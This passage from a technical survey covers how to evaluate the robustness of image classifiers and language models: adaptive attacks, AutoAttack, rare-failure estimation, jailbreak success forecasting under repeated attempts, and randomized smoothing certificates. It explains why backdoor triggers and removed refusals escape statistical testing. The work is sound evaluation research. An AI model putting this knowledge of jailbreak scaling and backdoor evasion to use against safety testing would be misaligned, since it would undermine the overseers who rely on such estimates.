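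Adversarial training has held up in these re-evaluations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests, but says that it scales poorly to large models, that its robustness does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and that it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Defences for language models have also been tested with weak attacks. Work from 2025 found that many published defences were far weaker under adaptive attack than reported, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations use only non-adaptive attacks.

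### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who runs them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test for any new defence. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. A model passes on an image only if all four attacks fail.

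The two PGD versions differ in their cost function. With the usual one, cross-entropy, multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant leaves its predictions unchanged but can make the gradient round to zero. The alternative is a ratio,

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Any constant cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time. On one model with 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images, the cross-entropy version left 89.5% and the ratio version left nothing.

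Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, which also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any other attack has achieved. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel. RobustBench currently lists 98 defended models in this table, none newer than 2024. These are some of its entries:

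| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best-known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
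| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is an addition to the top-ranked model. It raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points when tested with AutoAttack, but lowers it by 0.6 points when tested with an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model based on the 75.28% figure.

AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. RobustBench marks the k-Winners-Take-All and neural ODE entries as potentially unreliable, but not MeanSparse. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, which uses a fixed set of attacks.

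The leaderboard also excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs on each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them. An assessor who runs only AutoAttack on such a model has little basis for claiming that it is robust. Even for eligible models, each table covers only one type of change to the input, at one maximum size, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy against the size of the change, using several measures of size.

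Papers that report AutoAttack results do not always use the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Omitting an attack can only make a model look more robust, while using fewer images adds random error in either direction.

### Testing the attack

Several of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list also work as checks on any attack that searches within a budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist of evaluation mistakes, includes similar checks.

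| Check | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the perturbation budget | Success rises or stays level | The search gets stuck, since every change allowed before is still allowed |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Success reaches 100% | The attack misses errors that certainly exist |
| Compare full access with query access | Full access does at least as well | The gradient is misleading the attack |
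| Add iterations and restarts | Success levels off | The original attack stopped too early |

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed 100% of the time, because it can replace the whole image with one that the model assigns to another class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read ballot papers, one iterative attack still left accuracy at 16% when it could change every pixel to any value. The researchers concluded that gradients were masked, so they changed the attack.

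Thermometer encoding failed the access check in its developers' own results. The model kept 80% accuracy under their attack with full access, but only 67% on images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access can use those images too, so the true robust accuracy could not have been 80%.

The iteration check needs the most care, because the success rate of a stuck attack also levels off. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, and it tended to settle on a worse result than their self-adjusting version did. Restarts help expose this problem, and Tramèr and colleagues say restarts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. If success is still rising when the compute runs out, the assessor should report that too.

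An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against treating the list by Athalye and colleagues as conclusive, because some defences mask gradients without showing the listed signs. The 2019 checklist also describes its own items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Defences with a good record need checking too, since TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings (*Auto-ART*, 2026).

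Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, offer a more direct test, which works like a positive control in a laboratory. They plant a known weakness and see whether the attack finds it:

1. For each test image, draw random altered copies, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original image.
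3. Run the original attack on this modified model and record how often it succeeds.
4. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how hard the planted examples are to find.

The attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

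If the attack finds a planted example for all of 299 randomly chosen images, its miss rate on such examples is below 1% with 95% confidence. The assessor cannot use this 1% as m in the formula for robust accuracy, because the real weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted ones. A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the attack misses examples known to exist, the assessor has no reason to trust its failure to find examples in the original model.

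Only a certificate removes the dependence on the attack. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack result of 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Attackers with limited budgets

Some developers reply that the attackers in these tests are unrealistic, because real ones seldom have the model's weights or know how its defence works. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) makes this argument in support of its defence against attackers who can only send queries and read the model's scores. The defence adjusts the scores so that an attack guided by them searches in the wrong direction. An attacker would have to use queries to discover this before adapting to it.

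The researchers tested two versions with 100 queries per image. The first kept 81.36% accuracy against an ordinary attack, but only 57.31% once the attacker reversed the direction of the search. The second kept 78.34% against the ordinary attack and at least 76.41% against the two adaptive ones.

Athalye and colleagues accept threat models in which some things, such as the weights, are hidden from the attacker, but they reject artificial limits on computing power. They do not consider a model more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection is strongest when nothing stops the attacker from using more computing power. An operator can enforce a limit on queries, but an attacker with 50 accounts and 100 queries on each can make 5,000 queries, as many as Square Attack uses in AutoAttack.

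A test with a limited query budget can still prove a weakness, since any attack that succeeds within the budget would also succeed with a larger one. It also measures how often a particular attack succeeds within a stated number of queries, which is useful if the operator can enforce that limit. The assessor should report the success rate at the limit and plot success against the number of queries. If the curve is still climbing at 100 queries, even a small increase in the attacker's budget would make the reported robust accuracy too high.

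## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

If an attack's success rate is still rising when a test ends, the assessor has to estimate what would happen if the test continued. A similar problem arises when a test produces no failures. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 million takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Several methods need far fewer tests because they use information beyond the number of passes and failures, such as how close each input came to causing an error or how much the failure rate varies between prompts, but they rely on assumptions about failures that nobody has observed.

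### Multi-level splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced the measure behind probabilistic robustness. For an image that the model assigns to class c, they define a margin

s(x) = max_{i≠c} ( zᵢ(x) − z_c(x) ),

where zᵢ is the model's score for class i. The margin is negative while class c is ahead and reaches zero when another class draws level. If X is a randomly perturbed copy of the image, the failure probability is P( s(X) ≥ 0 ), and probabilistic robustness is one minus this. Plain random testing counts margins of −0.1 and −10 equally as passes, although the first input came much closer to an error.

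Multi-level splitting, which physicists used in 1951 to study particle transmission, makes use of that difference. Webb and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed images and compute their margins. Set the first level at the margin that the top 10% reach.
2. Discard the other 90%, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level or outside the permitted perturbations. This is a Markov chain, and it turns the duplicates into an approximately fresh sample of images above the level.
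4. Set a higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply the shares that reached each level.

The multiplication works because the probability of reaching zero equals the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. If there are eight levels and 10% of the sample at each stage reaches the next level, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸.

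With 1,000 steps per copy at each level, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. A plain random test of that size would have a 55% chance of producing at least one failure. If the samples at each level were independent, the splitting estimate would have a relative standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 14 billion tests to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same image remain correlated after they move.

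When a model has no errors, the levels never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. That zero is an estimate and doesn't prove that the model has no errors, though a nonzero result does prove that an error exists, because the procedure has found one.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, for which formal verification had settled 500 safety properties. Counterexamples existed for 172 of these, and splitting found one for each. Plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples per property. Both methods correctly found none for the other 328. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling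 to measure.

### Tolerated error rates and training

Rotation, blurring and colour shifts can change many pixels by large amounts and still leave an image recognisable. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) assesses models against random changes of this kind. The assessor chooses a tolerated error rate τ and a confidence level, and the model passes if the assessor can conclude with that confidence that its probability of error is below τ.

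A change passes the test only if it shifts every class probability by less than d, which is half the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities. This is stricter than checking the label, because shifts smaller than d can't change the label. For an image with top probabilities of 70% and 20%, d is 25 percentage points.

PRoA also lets the assessor keep adding samples until the answer is clear, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. It does this with a wider margin of error that holds whenever the assessor stops:

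ε(n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b) / n ),

where n is the number of samples so far and b depends on the confidence level. Estimating a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 samples, compared with about 18,000 for the equivalent bound with a fixed sample size. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works on large networks. It is unsuitable for very rare failures, though, because reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ would take more than 10¹⁶ samples.

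Researchers have also begun to train models for probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate altered images during training, as ordinary adversarial training does, but give less weight to those on which the model does worst. These are some of their results for one network on CIFAR-10, where PGD is the iterative attack described earlier:

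| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, smallest perturbations | Probabilistic robustness, largest perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, single-step attack | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

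Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 3.6 points of robustness to the largest random perturbations but loses 13.3 points of accuracy under attack. The model in the single-step row withstands 89% of the smallest random perturbations but almost no attacks, which shows how far the two measures can diverge. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be the wrong one when facing an effective adversary, because the closest error then matters more than how common errors are.

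### Forecasting the success of repeated attempts

For language models, assessors often need to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed when the attacker makes more attempts than they can test. This likelihood depends on how much success probabilities vary between prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b.

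A prompt with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of prompts still unbroken:

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ᴺ · θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1) / B(a, b) dθ = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

B(a, b) is the beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1. The factor (1 − θ)ᴺ only raises an exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is another beta function. For large N, the result is approximately

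( Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) ) · N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The power of N comes from the most resistant prompts. After N attempts, the survivors are mostly prompts with a success probability below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution their share is proportional to N⁻ᵃ.

With a = 0.5 and b = 20, the average success probability for one attempt is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. The table compares this case with one where every prompt has the same 2.4% probability.

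| Attempts per prompt | Prompts broken, Beta(0.5, 20) | Prompts broken, all identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.1% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.6% | almost 100% |

To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues count the successes in n attempts at each prompt and find the a and b that make those counts most likely. They then start from the observed success rate and extend it to N attempts:

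predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − observed success at n) · (n/N)ᵃ.

In the example, 59.4% after 100 attempts leads to a forecast of 87.2% after 1,000, about one point too high.

Tests of SABER used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000. Its mean absolute error over the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that takes each request's observed success rate as its true one. The baseline assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates the risk.

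SABER's forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. An assessor should therefore not treat the forecast as an upper limit.

The experiments also show that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalisation succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

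### Forecasting the worst prompt

SABER holds the list of prompts fixed and increases the number of attempts. A deployed model also receives new prompts, some of them more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst of these new prompts will be, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

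For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Theory suggests that for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = u · ψₙ + v,

where ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit u and v to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. The line then puts the figure at 0.56% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

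The main experiment used prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. The experiment used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are better suited to flagging a risk than to certifying that a rate is below a limit.

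Because the line depends on only ten prompts, the result varies with the test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but they note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Borrowing failures from an altered model

A harmful response can be rare even when the prompt is fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer, according to an automated judge.

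To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model produces response x, p(x) is the probability under the original model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

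(1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose 150 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is on average 1/3,000 as likely to produce those 150. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original model is then 0.3 × 1/3,000, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 responses, on average, to produce one harmful response. In tests on harmful requests and other unwanted behaviour, Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

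The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every response that the original can, but it can still be far too low in a small sample. For example, if the original model has two ways of giving a harmful answer and the altered model almost always uses one of them, a small sample will probably contain no examples of the other.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of a rare event by retraining the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested the method mainly on whether a particular token appears in the output, because they could compute the true probability independently. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training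 included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

A few samples carrying most of the weight is the usual warning sign of a poor estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that this sign can be absent even when the samples have missed an entire way of failing. Their training also needs a signal that rewards progress towards the event. A token's probability provides one, but such a signal is harder to construct for an event such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data.

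Pernice and Aranguri proposed a different use of an altered model in 2026. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed, and mixed the scores that the two models give to each possible next token:

mixed scores = α · original + (1 − α) · altered.

At α = 0 the mixture behaves like the altered model, and at α = 1 like the original. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They therefore measured the rate at values of α where compliance is common and extended the line to α = 1. If compliance falls from 20% at α = 0.6 to 2% at α = 0.7, the forecast for the original model is 0.002%.

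Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. In 100,000 attempts, some of these requests produced at least one harmful answer and others produced none. The method separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate. They also warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

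### When the tail changes shape

All these forecasts assume that failures beyond the test continue a pattern within it. For repeated attempts, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the pattern can change. Without a jailbreak, the share of unbroken prompts fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts k, as in SABER. When they added adversarial text to the prompts, some models followed a steeper curve:

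unbroken share ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

The exponential factor appears when the attack's probability of success is above some minimum for even the most resistant prompt. The Beta distribution has no such minimum, so it always includes prompts that are almost impossible to break. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential factor in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but not in a stronger GPT model, which suggests that it depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

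A small minimum success rate can be hard to detect in a short test. In the Beta example with a = 0.5 and b = 20, adding an independent 0.2% chance of success to every attempt raises the share of prompts broken after 100 attempts from 59% to 67%. Extrapolating from 67% with an exponent of 0.5 gives 89% after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 98%. The predicted share of unbroken prompts is therefore more than five times the true share.

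Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers another explanation for the exponential curve. Any finite list of prompts has a hardest one, and after enough attempts that prompt accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures to break the model. From then on the curve is exponential, whatever the wider population of prompts looks like. In Biroli's data, the curve became exponential later when the list contained more prompts.

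Biroli also disputes the power law. In an attack that adds random noise to a prompt's internal representation, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant prompts, fitted it to at most 100 noisy versions of each prompt, and predicted the results for up to 10,000. Predictions of the unbroken share were off by an average factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution.

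Both accounts may be right, since Biroli's model does not cover the optimised adversarial text that Halder and colleagues used. Under either account, a fixed power law makes the tested model look safer than it is at large numbers of attempts.

An unreliable judge could produce the same curve, because its false alarms make every prompt appear to have at least some minimum probability of success. In Biroli's study, one judge flagged 4.4% of responses, and human reviewers agreed with 14% of those flags. Another judge flagged 0.3%, and reviewers agreed with 79% of its flags. For one model, the curve became exponential after about 100 attempts under the more lenient definition of harm, but had not become exponential after 10,000 under the stricter one.

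An assessor can test for these problems by fitting the curve to the first 100 attempts and checking its forecast against the results of 1,000 or more attempts on some of the prompts. Repeating the fit on random subsets of the prompts shows whether a few prompts determine the result. Passing both checks supports a forecast only within the range of attempts tested.

### Why a backdoor defeats extrapolation

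No such check helps with a planted backdoor, because failures with the trigger need not be related to failures without it. On any test that lacks the trigger, the earlier model with a three-token trigger gives the same results as an otherwise identical model with no backdoor. Random tests will almost certainly never include the trigger, so any forecast based on them will almost certainly be the same for both models.

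Multi-level splitting can find a rare failure if the margin rises as inputs get closer to that failure. If a backdoor responds only to its complete three-token trigger, an input with two of the tokens can have the same margin as an input with none. The search then has no rising margin to follow, and may stop and return an estimate of zero. Webb and colleagues note that their method can miss errors confined to a region whose probability is zero or below the chosen minimum.

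The forecasts for language models fail for related reasons. SABER predicts the results of more attempts, but when the prompts lack the trigger, more attempts never activate the backdoor. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test, which would all come from ordinary prompts, so the line describes only other ordinary prompts. Importance sampling may correctly estimate that a given prompt fails one time in a billion, even though the same prompt fails every time with the trigger added. Removing a model's refusals does not solve this either, because it makes ordinary harmful answers more common without putting the trigger into the input.

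## Guaranteeing a prediction against small changes to the input

Unlike a forecast from test results, a certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size, including changes nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing, the main way to obtain a certificate for large networks, replaces a model's single answer with a majority vote over its answers to noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put the method into its standard form.

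### The smoothed classifier

Start with any image classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often when the image x carries random noise e:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + e) = c ), where e ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise added to each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The size of an attacker's change δ is its Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 can turn one value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

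Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns A for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 1.16 when σ is 0.5.

### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. The assessor knows that f labels at least a share p of the first cloud as A. If this guarantees that f also labels more than half of the second cloud as A, the attack cannot change the vote.

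To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who may design f freely, as long as a share p of the first cloud is labelled A. The opponent wants the A region to contain as little of the second cloud as possible, and so assigns A to the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, proves that no other choice does better. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

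exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the A side to hold a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves on the A side a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

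This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%.

The attacker chooses only the centre of the cloud, and random noise determines which copies f receives, whereas in an attack on an ordinary model, the attacker chooses the exact input the model receives.

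The proof makes no assumption about f, so it holds for a network of any size, including one with a backdoor. A trigger shorter than the certified radius cannot change g's label for that image. But most visible triggers are longer. For example, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black part of a colour image has a length of √27, or about 5.2.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R. Other classifiers can be robust well beyond their certified radius. In one constructed example, the smoothed label never changes, but the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

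### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p, with an error probability of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the limit in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

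The second sample must be new so that the choice of A does not bias the count. If step 1 picks the wrong candidate, the procedure usually abstains.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for A, the lower limit is 98.90% and the radius is 2.29σ, or about 1.15 at σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 are for A, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that can be certified with a sample of this size, even if f returns A for every input. The table gives this maximum for other sample sizes.

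| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Certified radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. In practice, the way to certify larger radii is to add more noise.

### What the error rate covers

The 0.001 is the probability, over the random noise, that the procedure issues a false certificate for one image. An assessor who certifies 10,000 images may issue up to 10 false certificates on average. How to correct for this depends on what the assessor is claiming.

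To claim that all 10,000 certificates are valid, the assessor can divide the permitted probability of error among them. A total of 0.001 allows 10⁻⁷ for each certificate, and the sum bounds the probability that any certificate is wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. This reduces the radius surprisingly little, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ for a unanimous vote and from 2.29σ to 2.27σ for 99,000 votes.

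More often the claim concerns certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. False certificates can inflate this share only slightly. If the observed share is s on m images, each certificate has error probability α, and ρ is the permitted error for the claim as a whole, Cohen and colleagues show that the true share is at least

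[ s − α − √( 2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − α).

With α and ρ both at 0.001, an observed 60% on 10,000 images gives a lower limit of 59.8%, and an observed 49% on 500 images gives a lower limit of 48.0%. These limits apply only to the images tested. For future images, the choice of test images adds further uncertainty, with a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way for 500 images.

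Trying several noise levels on an image and reporting the largest radius raises the error rate again. It also creates a gap in the proof, because an attacker's change to the image might change which noise level the system picks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) closes this gap by using a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and certifying that choice too. Each certificate gets half the permitted error, and the final radius is the smaller of their two radii.

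### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues (2019) trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones badly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead placed a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. One denoising pass worked better than the many passes these models use to generate images, possibly because each further pass adds noise and destroys information about the original.

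The table shows the best result at each radius. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. "Ordinary" is the same smoothed model's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset and radius | Certified, Cohen and colleagues | Ordinary | Certified, Carlini and colleagues | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 77% | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 66% | 65.5% | 91.2% |
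| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 66% | 35.5% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 44% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still described diffusion-based smoothing as the state of the art at small radii. Specially trained models do better at large radii, and one had already reached 23.4% on ImageNet at radius 3.0 when Carlini and colleagues made their comparison.

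Each column combines several models because the best noise level depends on the radius, but a deployed system is only one of these models. In the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, the model with σ = 0.25 certified 42% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0, while the model with σ = 1.00 certified 34% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. The ImageNet system built by Sun and colleagues uses a noise level chosen for each image. It has an ordinary accuracy of 74.0% and certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0.

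Certified accuracy can also mislead on its own. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer keeps that answer at every radius. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, labelling every image "cat" would give a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 system of Sun and colleagues has an ordinary accuracy of 70.5%, but its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 6.65%, which is lower than the constant classifier's.

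### The costs of smoothing

Noise lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. The ImageNet classifier used by Carlini and colleagues is right 88.6% of the time without smoothing. Smoothing reduces this to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model g, so an operator who certifies g but deploys the base classifier f to save computing time has no guarantee. Even the deployed vote only approximates g, because it uses a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 copies per ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds and led to abstention on 12% of images, while 10,000 copies took 15 seconds and led to abstention on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by pushing the vote close to a tie, which forces the system to abstain without changing g's label.

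Certification takes longer than prediction. In 2019, it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The diffusion-based system processes 825 CIFAR-10 images a second, so it needs about two minutes to process the 100,000 noisy copies used to certify one image. Certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks on one graphics processor.

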